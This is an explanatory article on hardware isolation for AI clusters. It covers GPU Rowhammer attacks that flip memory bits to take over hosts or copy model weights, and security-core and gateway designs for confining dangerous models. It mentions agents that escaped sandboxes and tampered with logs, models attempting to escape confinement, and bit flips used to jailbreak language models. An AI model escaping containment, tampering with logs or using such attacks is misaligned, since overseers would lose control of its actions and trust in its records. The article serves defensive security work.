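# Hardware security for AI clusters: security cores, hardware gateways and the isolation of model workloads

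## What an AI cluster contains and what isolation means

An AI cluster is a group of servers connected by a fast network that an organisation uses to train AI models or run them for users. Each server has processors (CPUs), accelerators that do most of the arithmetic (usually graphics processors, or GPUs), memory for both, and one or more network cards. Several programs, and sometimes several customers, use these parts at the same time. Software rules keep the programs and customers separate, and most security work goes into writing and enforcing those rules. Some attacks bypass this separation through the shared hardware, without breaking the rules.

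Engineers have proposed three hardware defences against such attacks. A security core is a processor core that the operator reserves for supervision, with private memory that no other core is wired to reach. A hardware gateway sits on the only path between two networks and enforces limits that the machines on either side cannot change. Physical isolation separates the machines that hold a model from everything else. In the strictest case, called an air gap, those machines have no network connection to outside systems. How well each defence works depends on where data travels inside a server and on who is attacking.

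### One request through a server

A user's question to a language model reaches the server's network card as packets. The card writes the packets straight into main memory without the CPU copying each byte, which is called direct memory access (DMA). Main memory consists of DRAM chips, which store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell. The cells sit in long rows.

Serving software on the CPU splits the text into tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) and queues the request with those of other users. To use the GPU, the software must go through the driver, a program in the privileged part of the operating system that allocates GPU memory and passes commands to the device. The tokens then move into the GPU's memory, again by DMA.

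GPU memory is also DRAM, of faster types called GDDR and HBM. A model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, are normally kept there for speed, so a thief would look for them there. *BOOST* (2026) describes a real server with 96 GB of GPU memory that delivers 3.63 TiB per second and 480 GB of CPU memory that delivers 476 GiB per second, which makes the GPU memory nearly eight times as fast.

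After the GPU computes each token, control returns to the CPU. *Blink* (Siavashi, Scazzariello and colleagues, 2026) explains that in every mainstream serving system, the CPU must then decide which requests stay in the batch, update the record of where each conversation's intermediate results lie in GPU memory, and launch the next step. An answer of several hundred tokens takes several hundred of these round trips. The CPU also handles any database lookups the model makes along the way. At the end, the CPU turns the tokens back into text, and the network card reads the text from main memory and sends it.

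Three mechanisms decide who may touch which memory on this path.

- Page tables. A program works with virtual addresses, and a memory management unit translates each one into a physical location by looking it up in a page table. Memory that appears nowhere in a program's page table is out of that program's reach. GPUs have page tables of their own, which the driver fills in. Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *GPUBreach*, point out that NVIDIA's GPUs keep these tables in GPU memory, in the same chips as the data they protect.
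- The IOMMU. Page tables on the CPU do not bind a device that uses DMA, so a separate hardware unit restricts which parts of main memory each device can reach. It checks where a device writes and never what it writes. The driver has to leave some buffers open so that the GPU can send it messages, and Lin and colleagues took control of a host machine through those buffers, from a GPU they had already compromised, with the IOMMU switched on.
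- The hypervisor. Where several customers rent parts of one machine, this layer of software divides it among isolated guests and supervises them. It typically keeps a further set of page tables that fixes which portions of physical memory each guest gets. The hypervisor's own data usually sit in the same DRAM.

Siavashi and colleagues built a system, also called Blink, that removes the host CPU from this path once the model has loaded. A network card with its own processor cores writes each prompt directly into a buffer in GPU memory, and a small program that stays on the GPU does the scheduling. Fewer components handle the user's text, but the network card can now write into GPU memory, so anyone who relies on this design has to trust the card and its software. Redesigns for speed, like this one, often unintentionally change which components have to be trusted.

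### Isolation as a claim about two parties

A workload is isolated from a particular party if that party cannot read its data, change its work or stop it. Security engineers call these properties confidentiality, integrity and availability. A workload can have one without another, since a party that cannot read its data may still be able to stop it.

Siavashi and colleagues measured how one program slowed another without breaking any access rule. They ran a language model on an NVIDIA H100 GPU and, on the same server's CPUs, a program that compresses a large file. The compressor had no access to the model's memory and did not use the GPU. At the heavier of two load settings, the model's output fell from 7,475 tokens per second to 1,961, and the slowest one per cent of requests waited about 21 seconds for a first token, up from 0.15 seconds. The two programs were competing for the CPU's caches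 (small, fast memories that hold recently used data) and its address-translation hardware. Reserving six cores for the model was the most effective single remedy, but the server still completed 17 per cent fewer requests than it did without the compressor. Partitioning the cache brought the rate of cache misses almost back to normal but barely changed the longest pauses between tokens. The team was arguing for its own CPU-free design, so it had reason to choose a program that causes heavy interference, but an attacker would have reason to do the same.

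The rules in that experiment are an example of logical isolation, in which software or privilege modes built into the processor separate parties that share hardware. In physical isolation, the parties share no hardware. *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of security measures from the US standards agency NIST, lets organisations choose either kind for their networks and notes that the degree of isolation depends on the mechanism. A newer entry in the catalogue, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-49*, rates hardware-enforced separation as stronger than separation by software.

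Physical isolation also comes in degrees. Open Security Architecture's *SC-32 System Partitioning* describes three: separate racks in one room, separate rooms, and separate sites. Two racks in one room may share a power feed, and NIST warns that separate systems in one building often share wiring closets and cable routes. A claim that systems share no parts therefore covers only a particular list of parts, and it is useful to check what that list leaves out.

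Many operators already isolate model workloads to a considerable degree. According to Siavashi and colleagues, the dominant way to serve language models is to give each workload a whole machine, mainly because this makes performance predictable. Other workloads in the same data centres share machines, and operators have a financial reason to fill the model servers' idle CPUs too. Even a dedicated machine shares the network and the operator's management software with the rest of the fleet.

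### What has to work, and what leaks anyway

Every claim of isolation depends on a set of components working correctly, called the *trusted computing base (TCB)*. NIST's glossary defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software protection mechanisms in a system that enforce a security policy. A component is "trusted" in this sense because the isolation may fail if it fails, whether or not it has been shown to be reliable. For two customers sharing one GPU, the TCB includes the driver, the operating system kernel beneath it, the firmware on the GPU's own management processor, the DRAM cells that hold the page tables, and the hypervisor if there is one.

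Few designs list the components that must be trusted. *GUILLOTINE* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) does so for a proposed hypervisor that would confine dangerous AI models. Its list contains the supervising software, the special chips beneath it, physical fail-safes such as a mechanism that disconnects the network cables, and a detector that judges whether the model is misbehaving. Human administrators are partly trusted, and important decisions need a vote among them. The whole design depends on the detector, but the proposal treats it as a black box and does not specify how it would work.

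Some information leaks even when the whole trusted computing base works as designed. A side channel is a leak through the physical effects of computing. NIST's entry on the *Side-Channel Attack* lists timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic and acoustic emissions. On a shared processor, the usual sources are the caches and the branch predictors, which are circuits that guess which instruction comes next. Mickens and colleagues note that both can hold traces of a guest's activity and the hypervisor's at the same time, regardless of privilege-mode restrictions. A program can time its own memory accesses to infer something about what a neighbouring program has been doing. Given enough time, a neighbouring program could also measure the contention that slowed the language model in the compression experiment.

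### Four attackers

*SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, sorts attackers by the access they start with, from remote use of a service to physical access to the hardware. Starting access matters because it determines which defences the attacker has already got past. Four cases matter most for AI clusters.

**Another tenant on the same GPU.** This attacker has paid to run code on the machine. Programs from different users can take turns on a GPU or, with NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service, run on it at the same time. The tenant is allowed to allocate memory, choose its own access patterns, time its accesses and fill the caches. Lin and colleagues assume only this access at the start of their attack, which repeatedly accesses memory to flip bits in neighbouring rows. *GPUThor* (2026) presents another attack of this kind and counts four earlier ones on GPU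 memory.

**An outside intruder.** The weakest attacker in the survey by Banerjee and colleagues can only send requests to a public service, and so is limited to hostile prompts and competing for resources. Most serious intruders look for a software flaw or a stolen password to get further, and one who gains administrator rights on a host can watch its drivers and manipulate its scheduler. Software flaws are not rare. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND counted 21 high-severity vulnerabilities in nine years in OpenSSL, the software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic.

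**An insider** such as an administrator already has the rights that an intruder has to steal. **Anyone with physical access** to the machine can also copy memory contents or connect to debugging ports. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of a device. For a customer who rents servers, the cloud company also belongs in this group, since it controls both the hypervisor and the building. Manufacturers offer limited help because the threat models for commercial AI accelerators leave out physical attacks, according to the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from AI laboratories.

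**A model that acts against its operator.** The attacker that Mickens and colleagues consider is a finished, deployed model that tries, by accident or by intent, to escape confinement. Such a model is inside the perimeter from the start and has a legitimate reason to receive inputs and send outputs. What else it can do depends on what the operator has connected. A model that only emits text cannot choose which memory addresses the GPU accesses. If it can write programs and run them on the cluster, as agents routinely do, it can do roughly what the hostile tenant can, and access to internal tools lets it do some of what the insider can. Thiergart and colleagues class misaligned models as a distinct form of insider threat. They expect defences against state attackers to cover much of the problem, and their draft contains no measures specifically for misaligned models.

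### RAND's security levels

Discussions of how much protection an AI company needs mostly use a scale from the same RAND report. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, and defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

- SL1: amateurs, and attackers who try everyone at random.
- SL2: professionals making opportunistic attempts of moderate effort.
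- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders.
- SL4: most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most of the top-priority operations of the handful of most capable states.

The levels include insiders only from SL3 upward, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Systems at the lower four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, while SL5 requires only that someone "could plausibly" claim so. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. Its experts agreed closely about the lower levels but hardly at all about the upper ones. Some thought the measures for SL3 would stop anybody, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Side-channel attacks were among the threats they disagreed about most. This disagreement leaves little basis for precise requirements at SL5 and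 is a reason to read the levels more as statements about attackers than as certificates.

RAND's scale considers only the theft of weights, so a system could meet a level and remain open to sabotage. Thiergart and colleagues widened the aim to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and defined the opponent as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and their draft requires, among many other things, an air-gapped network. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) applies the five-level scheme to research know-how. Hardware can do less to protect know-how than weights, because weights are a large file in a known place, while a person can pass on an algorithmic idea in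 a short conversation.

The three defences cover the four attackers unevenly. The table assumes that each one works as its designers intend.

| Attacker | Security core with private memory | Hardware gateway | Physical isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant on the same GPU | Protects the supervisor; other tenants' data stay exposed | Little effect inside a server | Takes the attacker off the hardware |
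| Outside intruder | Keeps supervision running after a break-in on the host | Limits what can leave the network | Removes the network route, given an air gap |
| Insider or person with physical access | Resists an administrator's software, but not a probe on the chip | Slows theft over the network, but not theft by hand | Depends on guards, locks and vetting |
| Model acting against its operator | Keeps the monitor out of the model's reach | Limits what the model can send | Leaves fewer systems within reach |

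## Rowhammer: how one program can change another's memory

Rowhammer is a fault in DRAM chips that lets a program change data it has no permission to write. The program reads its own memory many thousands of times in quick succession, and the electrical disturbance drains charge from cells in neighbouring rows until some of them flip from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The page tables allow these reads because the program owns the memory it is reading.

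Researchers first described the fault publicly in 2014, in DDR3 memory, and for ten years nearly all the work on it concerned CPUs. In 2025 a team at the University of Toronto flipped bits in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU. Four more GPU attacks followed in 2026, and the latest took over the host machine while the GPU's error correction was on.

### Rows, charge and refresh

Each DRAM cell stores charge in a capacitor, which a transistor connects to a wire. A row of cells stores one or two kilobytes, and tens of thousands of rows form a bank. The RTX A6000, a workstation card on which all five GPU attacks have worked, has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory in 384 banks of 65,536 rows each.

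All the rows of a bank share one row buffer. To read even one byte, the memory controller (the circuit that sends commands to the DRAM chips) has to activate the whole row, which connects all its cells to the buffer. It has to close that row before it can activate another in the same bank.

Capacitors leak, so the controller periodically refreshes each row by restoring its charge. Activating a row slightly speeds up leakage in the physically adjacent rows. A few thousand activations do no harm, because the next refresh restores the full charge. A bit flips only if activations of adjacent rows exceed a threshold between refreshes.

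*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) reports a lowest measured threshold of about 12,300 activations in the A6000's memory. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues) cites reported thresholds of about 139,000 for older DDR3 memory, 10,000 for DDR4 and 4,800 for LPDDR4, the low-power type. It attributes the decline to smaller capacitors packed more closely together. Bits can flip in either direction because a charge stands for 1 in some cells and 0 in others. On one of Hu and colleagues' cards, 347 of 379 flips went from 0 to 1.

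The threshold also varies from one measurement to the next. In *DiscoRD*, Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2026) tested 212 DDR4 chips and measured the thresholds of 317,985 rows a thousand times each. The lowest threshold in a chip varied so much that a designer would need a safety margin of 21 per cent to cover all the flips the researchers saw. The weakest row in a bank in one measurement could rank 213th in another. Holding a row open for longer lowers the number of activations needed, an effect known as RowPress. Manufacturers do not publish thresholds for their chips, so a system designer has to find them by testing, and one test that produces no flips is weak evidence that a chip is safe.

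### How many activations fit before a refresh

The GDDR6 standard requires the controller to refresh every row within a window of 32 milliseconds. The controller spreads this work over many refresh commands, which come about every 1.9 microseconds and each cover a small group of rows. The window therefore contains

32 ms ÷ 1.9 µs ≈ 16,800 intervals.

An attack that activates the row beside its target once per interval, as GPUHammer did, reaches about 16,800 activations before the refresh. That is only 1.4 times the lowest threshold on the A6000, so it can flip only the weakest cells. The *GPUThor* team found a way to raise the average to 6.6 activations per interval:

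16,800 × 6.6 ≈ 111,000 activations,

or nine times the lowest threshold.

Olgun and colleagues give a reason to expect a large jump between those two figures. In their chips, about 90 per cent of rows had thresholds above 1.5 to 2 times the chip's minimum. An attack that reaches nine times the minimum can therefore flip bits in many more rows than one that reaches 1.4 times, which can affect only a small minority. Their chips were DDR4, and GDDR6 may be distributed differently, but the GPU results show a similar jump, from two flips per bank for the first attack on the A6000 to 14,311 for the latest.

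The exact length of the window doesn't matter much. GPUHammer reports a window of only 22 milliseconds on an A6000, but still about 16,000 activations per window. The refresh commands on that card must come closer together, roughly every 1.4 microseconds.

### Defences inside the memory system

Since DDR4, manufacturers have built a defence called target row refresh into memory chips. The chip tracks rows that the controller activates unusually often and gives their neighbours an extra refresh. Lin and colleagues inferred that the tracker in the A6000's memory follows at most 16 rows per bank, and an attacker can overwhelm it by keeping more rows than that busy. *GPUThor* concludes that the extra refreshes come only about once in 72 refresh intervals, where earlier work had assumed one per interval. CPU memory has the same weakness. According to Hu and colleagues, an attack called TRRespass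 caused bit flips despite this defence on roughly 30 per cent of modern DDR4 modules.

Refresh management moves part of the job to the memory controller. The controller counts the activations in each bank, and when the count reaches a limit, it must stop activating rows there until the chip has had time for protective refreshes. The DDR5, GDDR6 and HBM3 standards now include this feature, but studies that Hu and colleagues cite found that the memory controllers of CPUs with DDR5 don't use it. Some GPUs with GDDR6X, a faster variant of GDDR6, apparently do. A stricter scheme, per-row activation counting, counts activations separately for each row and lets the chip make the controller pause. In 2025, Lin and colleagues knew of no commercial system that had adopted either scheme.

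The third defence, ECC, repairs bits after they flip. GPUs like the A6000 use a type of ECC that corrects one flipped bit per word and detects two. On these cards, a word is 128 bits (16 bytes) plus some check bits.

A textbook version of the code shows why it can reliably detect no more than two flipped bits. It numbers every bit of the word, including the check bits. It sets the check bits so that the number of 1s is even and the position numbers of all the 1s combine to zero under exclusive-or, an operation on binary numbers in which any number combined with itself gives zero. On each read, the controller counts the 1s and combines their position numbers again.

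- One flip, at position 5. The number of 1s is now odd and the positions combine to 5. The controller flips bit 5 back, and the program never notices.
- Two flips, at positions 5 and 40. The number of 1s is even again, but the positions combine to 45. No single flip can cause that, so the controller knows that the word is damaged. It cannot repair it, because positions 1 and 44 would also give 45, as would many other pairs. It reports an uncorrectable error.
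- Three flips, at positions 5, 40 and 77. The number of 1s is odd and the positions combine to 96, exactly as if bit 96 alone had flipped. The controller "repairs" bit 96 and records a success. The word now has four wrong bits, and the program carries on with it.

Engineers call the last case silent data corruption. NVIDIA keeps its error-correcting code secret, but *GPUThor* reports all three outcomes on a real card, including the wrongly repaired fourth bit. The paper infers that there are eight check bits for every 128 bits of data. The code would need at least nine to catch every double flip, so either the layout differs a little from the inference or some double flips go unnoticed.

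### Five attacks on GPU memory

Reports of these attacks count flips per card, per bank, per gigabyte or per hour, so the figures are easy to mix up. For example, Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) quotes a total of 202 flips for the GeForge attack on an A6000, which is 2.2 flips per bank. The table uses the per-gigabyte rates from the *GPUThor* paper, all for an A6000 with ECC off.

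| Attack | Flips per GB | Settings for the main result | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | ECC off | Ruined the accuracy of image classifiers |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | ECC off, IOMMU off | Read and wrote all of the host's memory |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | ECC off, IOMMU off | Took control of the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | ECC off, IOMMU on | Took control of the host |
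| GPUThor (2026) | 114,488 | ECC on, IOMMU on or off | Took control of the host |

In GPUHammer, Lin and colleagues hammered four banks of a single A6000 and found eight bit flips, with at least one in each bank. They then used the flips to attack another program that was running image classifiers on the same card. The classifiers stored their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers. Flipping the top bit of the exponent from 0 to 1 multiplies a weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655, and one such weight can outweigh everything else in the network.

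The researchers tried this on five models whose accuracy on a standard test ranged from 57 to 80 per cent. One flip in the right place cut every model's accuracy to 0.12 per cent or less. Finding that place took luck, so they made 50 attempts per model, in about half an hour, and reported the worst damage. On average, eight attempts were enough. Only two of the four flips they tried could hit the top bit of an exponent, and the other two changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Models with 32-bit weights were not seriously damaged, because none of the eight flips fell on the top exponent bit.

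An operator would soon notice a model that gets almost everything wrong, so this is crude sabotage. In a subtler use of flipped bits, which Lin, Yan and colleagues mention in GPUBreach, other researchers have changed the weights of large language models to jailbreak them, or make them ignore their safety training.

**GDDRHammer.** Hu and colleagues tested 25 cards and got flips on 16 of the 17 RTX A6000s, so the problem is not limited to one bad chip. On one A6000, their technique produced 379 flips, compared with 11 for the GPUHammer code in the same four banks. In a separate six-hour test, the 16 vulnerable cards ranged from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Because cards vary this much, comparisons between attacks that were each tested on one card, like most in the table, deserve some caution.

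Hu and colleagues attacked page tables as well as weights. An entry in a GPU page table holds the address of a block of physical memory, and one flipped bit can point the entry at a different block. If that block also contains page tables, the attacking program can write its own permissions. Each entry also records whether the address is in the GPU's memory or the CPU's, so a program that controls the table can reach the host's memory too. With ECC off, an ordinary user's program read and wrote all of the host's memory. The attack took 63 seconds on average over 100 trials, not counting a preliminary search for usable flips. Only about 9 per cent of the flips were usable, so the number of flips matters to an attacker.

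**GeForge** does much the same one level up, in the directory that points to the page tables. Schneier on Security quotes a figure of 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060, a consumer card, so the fault is not confined to workstation models.

**GPUBreach.** The IOMMU blocks the route that GDDRHammer and GeForge used. GPUBreach got around it through the driver's open buffers and gave the attacker a root shell, which is full administrator control of the machine. Lin and colleagues also used their control of the GPU's page tables for attacks that don't touch the host. They read secret keys from NVIDIA's library for post-quantum cryptography, copied language-model weights out of GPU memory, and changed a single branch instruction in the library that does the matrix arithmetic. That change cut models' accuracy from as much as 80 per cent to zero without altering the weights, so checking the weights for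 tampering would not reveal it.

Copying weights may be the most serious of these results for AI companies, because the thief needs only permission to run programs on a GPU that also holds someone else's model.

### What happened with ECC on

All four of those attacks depended on ECC being off. *GPUThor* was the first to get past it. It also measured flips with ECC off, hammering four banks on each of four workstation cards (the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000) for a day per bank, and found between 72,768 and 377,552 flips per gigabyte. The best-known attack on DDR4 memory reaches about 550,000. *GPUThor* reports up to 23,500 times more flips than earlier work, but that figure compares its result on an A5000 with GPUHammer's on an A6000. When both attacks were run on the same cards, *GPUThor* produced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the A5000 and 2,602 times as many on the A6000.

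Those flips left 387 words of 16 bytes with two flipped bits each and two words with three. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the words with two flips and both words with three.

Probability explains why ECC withstood the earlier attacks but not this one. If *n* flips fall at random among *N* words, about *n*²/2*N* words will receive two of them. A bank on the A5000 holds 4.2 million words and had 23,597 flips on average, which predicts 66 double flips per bank, or about 265 in four banks. The team found 306. For the A6000, the same calculation predicts 49, and the team found 53. At GPUHammer's rate of two flips per bank, fewer than one bank in a million would contain a double flip. The number of double flips grows with the square of the flip rate, so an attack that flips ten times as many bits causes a hundred times as many errors that ECC cannot correct. The number of triple flips grows with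 the cube of the flip rate.

The team could switch ECC on only for its own A6000, because the cloud provider that owned the other three cards did not offer the setting. On its own card, the team found 94 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption across four banks. Each kind of error led to a different attack.

An uncorrectable error shuts down every program on the card until someone resets it. The team could cause about one an hour. If each reset takes about 20 minutes, as one study of cloud systems found, the machine is out of service for about five and a half hours a day. The team caused nine such errors in one memory bank in less than 18 hours. After the ninth, the card reports itself as defective and qualifies for replacement under NVIDIA's warranty policy.

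After ECC detects a double flip, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop, and a running program can still use the corrupted page table in that time. That was long enough for the team to become root on the host if the IOMMU was off. The silent corruption didn't trigger a shutdown, so the team could use the slower GPUBreach attack to become root even with the IOMMU on.

Both versions needed about four days of preparation on the card, then under two minutes for the attack itself. With ECC off, the whole process takes about a minute. ECC therefore still slows the attacker a lot, which might give an operator who watches for odd behaviour time to notice. The evidence for the worst case is limited to one silent corruption across four of the 384 banks of one card, with the attacker as the card's only user. It proves that the attack is possible but gives almost no idea of how often it would work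 on other cards.

### Memory that has not flipped

No one has shown a GPU Rowhammer attack on the types of memory that large AI clusters mostly use. Data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100 use HBM. Lin and colleagues tried the GPUHammer attack on an A100 and an RTX 3080 and got no bit flips on either. Hu and colleagues tested eight RTX 6000 cards of the newer Ada generation and also got none. The much stronger attack in *GPUThor* caused no flips on an A30, which has HBM2, or on several other models, including the A10, L4, L40 and RTX 4090.

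These tests could have missed vulnerable memory. The GPUThor team hammered only one gigabyte per card in these tests, so a card with one weak cell in every ten gigabytes would probably have passed. The attack patterns also exploit how target row refresh works on one generation of GDDR6 chips. A card with a different version of that defence might resist these patterns but be vulnerable to others. The HBM2e in an A100 also has error correction inside the chip, which repairs single flips before anyone can see them.

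HBM cells can flip, and Lin and colleagues report that laboratory tests of HBM2 chips put the threshold at around 20,000 activations. That is higher than the 12,300 they measured in GDDR6 but far below the 110,000 that GPUThor reaches on GDDR6, so the threshold alone is unlikely to explain why hammering failed on the A30. Unlike an attacker, laboratory testers drive the chip directly from test equipment. They usually turn off regular refresh, as Olgun and colleagues describe for DDR4, which also turns off target row refresh. Such tests show that the cells are vulnerable, but not that a program on a working GPU could flip them.

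There is even less evidence about HBM2e and HBM3, the memory types in more recent data-centre GPUs. Lin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no one had studied them, for lack of open test equipment. A year later, *GPUThor* still listed attacks on HBM3 as future work. HBM3 has 32 error-correction bits for every 272 bits of data, nearly twice the proportion in GDDR6. The GPUThor team nevertheless expects it to remain vulnerable to multi-bit flips, because researchers have already defeated the error correction inside DDR5 chips.

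The same servers also contain ordinary DDR memory for their CPUs, and the evidence that this memory is vulnerable to Rowhammer is much stronger. Hu and colleagues list attacks on DDR4 servers with ECC and on DDR5 with error correction in the chip. An operator whose GPUs all use HBM avoids the published GPU attacks but still has to deal with the older attacks on CPU memory.

No one has reported a GPU Rowhammer attack outside a laboratory. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* said in July 2025 that nobody was exploiting the flaw, and the security notices of August 2026 mention only demonstrations by researchers. But a successful attack could leave few traces, because a crash from an uncorrectable error looks much like one caused by a failing memory chip.

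### NVIDIA's advice and what it costs

The Toronto team told NVIDIA about GPUHammer on 15 January 2025. NVIDIA published its first advisory on 9 July, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*, a post on an academic computing centre's mailing list. The main advice was to enable system-level ECC on workstation and data-centre GPUs from the Volta generation to Blackwell. The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA as saying that the risk depends on the DRAM device, platform, design specification and system settings.

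ECC is off by default on these cards because it slows programs and takes up memory. Lin and colleagues found that it slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3 to 10 per cent and reduced memory bandwidth by up to 12 per cent. The check bits take up a little over 6 per cent of the memory, or about 3 GB of the card's 48. Many users had left ECC off. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. Some large clouds also let a customer's virtual machine turn ECC off, so an attacker who is a customer could disable it.

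The same group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025 and then to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid a $600 bounty, and NVIDIA replied that it might update its notice. The attack became public on 3 April 2026, days after GDDRHammer and GeForge. The *GPUThor* team informed NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked it to keep the findings private until 25 August.

On that day OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computing capacity for researchers, passed NVIDIA's new guidance on to its members. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now advises operators to combine it with a working IOMMU, use data-centre products where they need more assurance, review how they share GPUs, and watch for memory errors and unexpected resets. OSG adds that a driver update alone does not fully fix this kind of hardware problem.

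NVIDIA advises that a properly configured IOMMU can "block or substantially limit" the route from the GPU to the host. That is true for the version of GPUThor that relies on uncorrectable errors, but GPUBreach and the version of GPUThor that uses silent corruption both worked with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU also does not protect other users of the same GPU, because an attacker can reach their data without going through the host.

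Monitoring also has gaps. *GPUThor* reports that the card's counter of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and then largely stops. The mechanism that retires damaged rows responds only to uncorrectable errors, so silent corruption does not trigger it. A sudden rise in corrected errors would still be a useful warning, because an attacker who faces ECC has to hammer for days. An operator would have to collect these counts from every card and have someone review them.

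Hu and colleagues call ECC a stopgap and argue that only changes to the hardware can remove the fault. The possible changes are refresh management, per-row counting and stronger ECC. All of them sacrifice some speed, memory or chip area, and no one has measured how much on GPUs. None of them helps cards already in use. Owners of those cards can mainly limit which data a bit flip can affect, by keeping page tables physically away from users' data or by not putting unrelated users on the same card.

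## Security cores with their own memory

A hypervisor normally keeps its data in the same DRAM as the programs it supervises, so a program that can flip bits in that DRAM may be able to take over the machine. A security core with private memory removes this risk by keeping the supervisor's data in separate memory and running its code on a separate processor core.

The most detailed design of this kind for AI is Guillotine, which Mickens and colleagues proposed for confining dangerous models. They described it in a short workshop paper but did not build the processor or measure anything, and no one appears to have built it since. Apple's devices and a research prototype from the Chinese Academy of Sciences use parts of the same idea and give some evidence of its overhead.

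### What separates the supervisor from the model

The full idea combines three properties:

- The supervising software runs on cores that never run model or tenant code.
- Its code and data sit in memory that the other cores have no wires to reach.
- The supervising cores can stop the other cores and read their memory, and the other cores cannot do the same in return.

Leaving out the physical connection to a memory protects it more strongly than an access rule does. A software fault cannot add a wire to a chip, but an access rule can fail if the page table contains a mistake or a bit flip changes it.

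Ordinary hypervisors depend on access rules. They run on the same cores as their guests, in a more privileged processor mode, and each core switches between hypervisor and guest. This sharing creates side channels, which Mickens and colleagues consider unacceptable because a model could use them to learn how its confinement works and then look for a way out.

A confidential virtual machine is a guest whose memory the processor hides from everything else on the machine, including the hypervisor. Unlike a security core with its own memory, it runs on shared cores and keeps its data in shared DRAM. The protection also makes the guest harder to supervise. *RealmEye* (2026) describes an intruder who breaks into such a guest through its network services, copies the model's weights and hides the activity. The hypervisor cannot detect any of this by inspecting memory, because the processor denies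 it access.

*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by putting the supervisor in its own confidential virtual machine. An AI agent runs in a second one, and all its file and network requests pass through the supervisor's. The team wanted protection that would survive a complete takeover of the agent's machine, because agents had escaped software sandboxes and some had tampered with logs. Airlock has the advantage of running, with modified firmware, on a processor architecture that Arm has already designed. But its supervisor can inspect only the agent's requests, not its memory, and the guarantees do not cover violations of the platform's hardware assumptions, presumably including Rowhammer.

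### How Guillotine divides the processor

Guillotine has model cores and security cores, which are called hypervisor cores. After start-up, a model core runs only the model's code. On a CPU, that code is mostly the software that queues requests and prepares work for the GPU. Each kind of core has its own caches and DRAM. The security cores can also access the model cores' DRAM over a private bus while the model cores are halted.

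A separate set of control wires lets a security core do the following to a model core:

- pause it, run it one instruction at a time, resume it or switch it off;
- read and change its registers while it is paused;
- set watchpoints on chosen pieces of code or memory locations;
- wipe its caches and predictors, where a model might otherwise leave information for itself to find later;
- fix which pages of memory may contain executable code.

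Model cores have no instructions that reach the state of a security core, so control runs one way.

The model has to stop while a supervisor inspects memory. Even at full speed, the server described in *BOOST* would need almost a second to read all of its CPU memory. A supervisor could do that occasionally but not for every request, so routine checks would have to cover small regions or rely on watchpoints.

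The lock on executable pages is meant to stop a model from adding new code to itself while it runs. The core's memory management unit stores the start and end of the region that holds approved code. It rejects any page-table entry that would make those pages writable or make other pages executable. Mickens and colleagues say this needs little extra hardware and compare it to a protection that Apple already uses. The security cores lock their own memory in the same way once they have loaded the hypervisor.

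This lock offers only limited protection. An interpreter, such as the one that runs Python, treats a program as data, so a model with access to an interpreter can run new programs without creating an executable page. A model's behaviour also depends mainly on its weights, which are data too. Mickens and colleagues mention protecting pages that contain weights when they compare their design with RAND's report, but their description of the processor mentions protection only for code.

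### Input and output through a shared region

Model cores cannot operate any device directly. If the model's software wants to send a network packet, for example, the exchange takes four steps:

1. The model core writes the request into a region of DRAM that both kinds of core can reach.
2. It sends an interrupt, a signal that makes a security core stop and attend to the request.
3. The security core examines the request and, if it is acceptable, operates the network card itself.
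4. The security core writes the result into the shared region and interrupts the model core.

The supervisor grants access one device at a time. Each grant, called a port, corresponds to an address in the shared region, and a model without a device's port cannot request that device. Mickens and colleagues rule out the hardware features that cloud companies use to give guests direct access to a network card, because the supervisor must be able to monitor every exchange. It can also log them all for later review.

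A hostile model could send so many interrupts that the security core would have no time for anything else. The core's interrupt controller therefore limits how fast they arrive, an idea that Guillotine takes from the iPhone's security processor.

### What the hypervisor can leave out

Separate cores make several parts of a normal hypervisor unnecessary.

- **The extra set of page tables.** A normal hypervisor uses these to keep guests out of its own memory. In Guillotine, the wiring does that.
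- **The hypervisor mode.** A normal processor interrupts a guest that tries a sensitive instruction, and the hypervisor then imitates the instruction's effect safely. Model cores have no instruction that could affect the supervisor, so there is nothing to catch.
- **Virtual interrupts.** A model core handles its own timers and its own errors, such as division by zero.
- **Scheduling and memory allocation.** The supervisor hands a set of cores and memory to a model, and the model's software decides how to use them.

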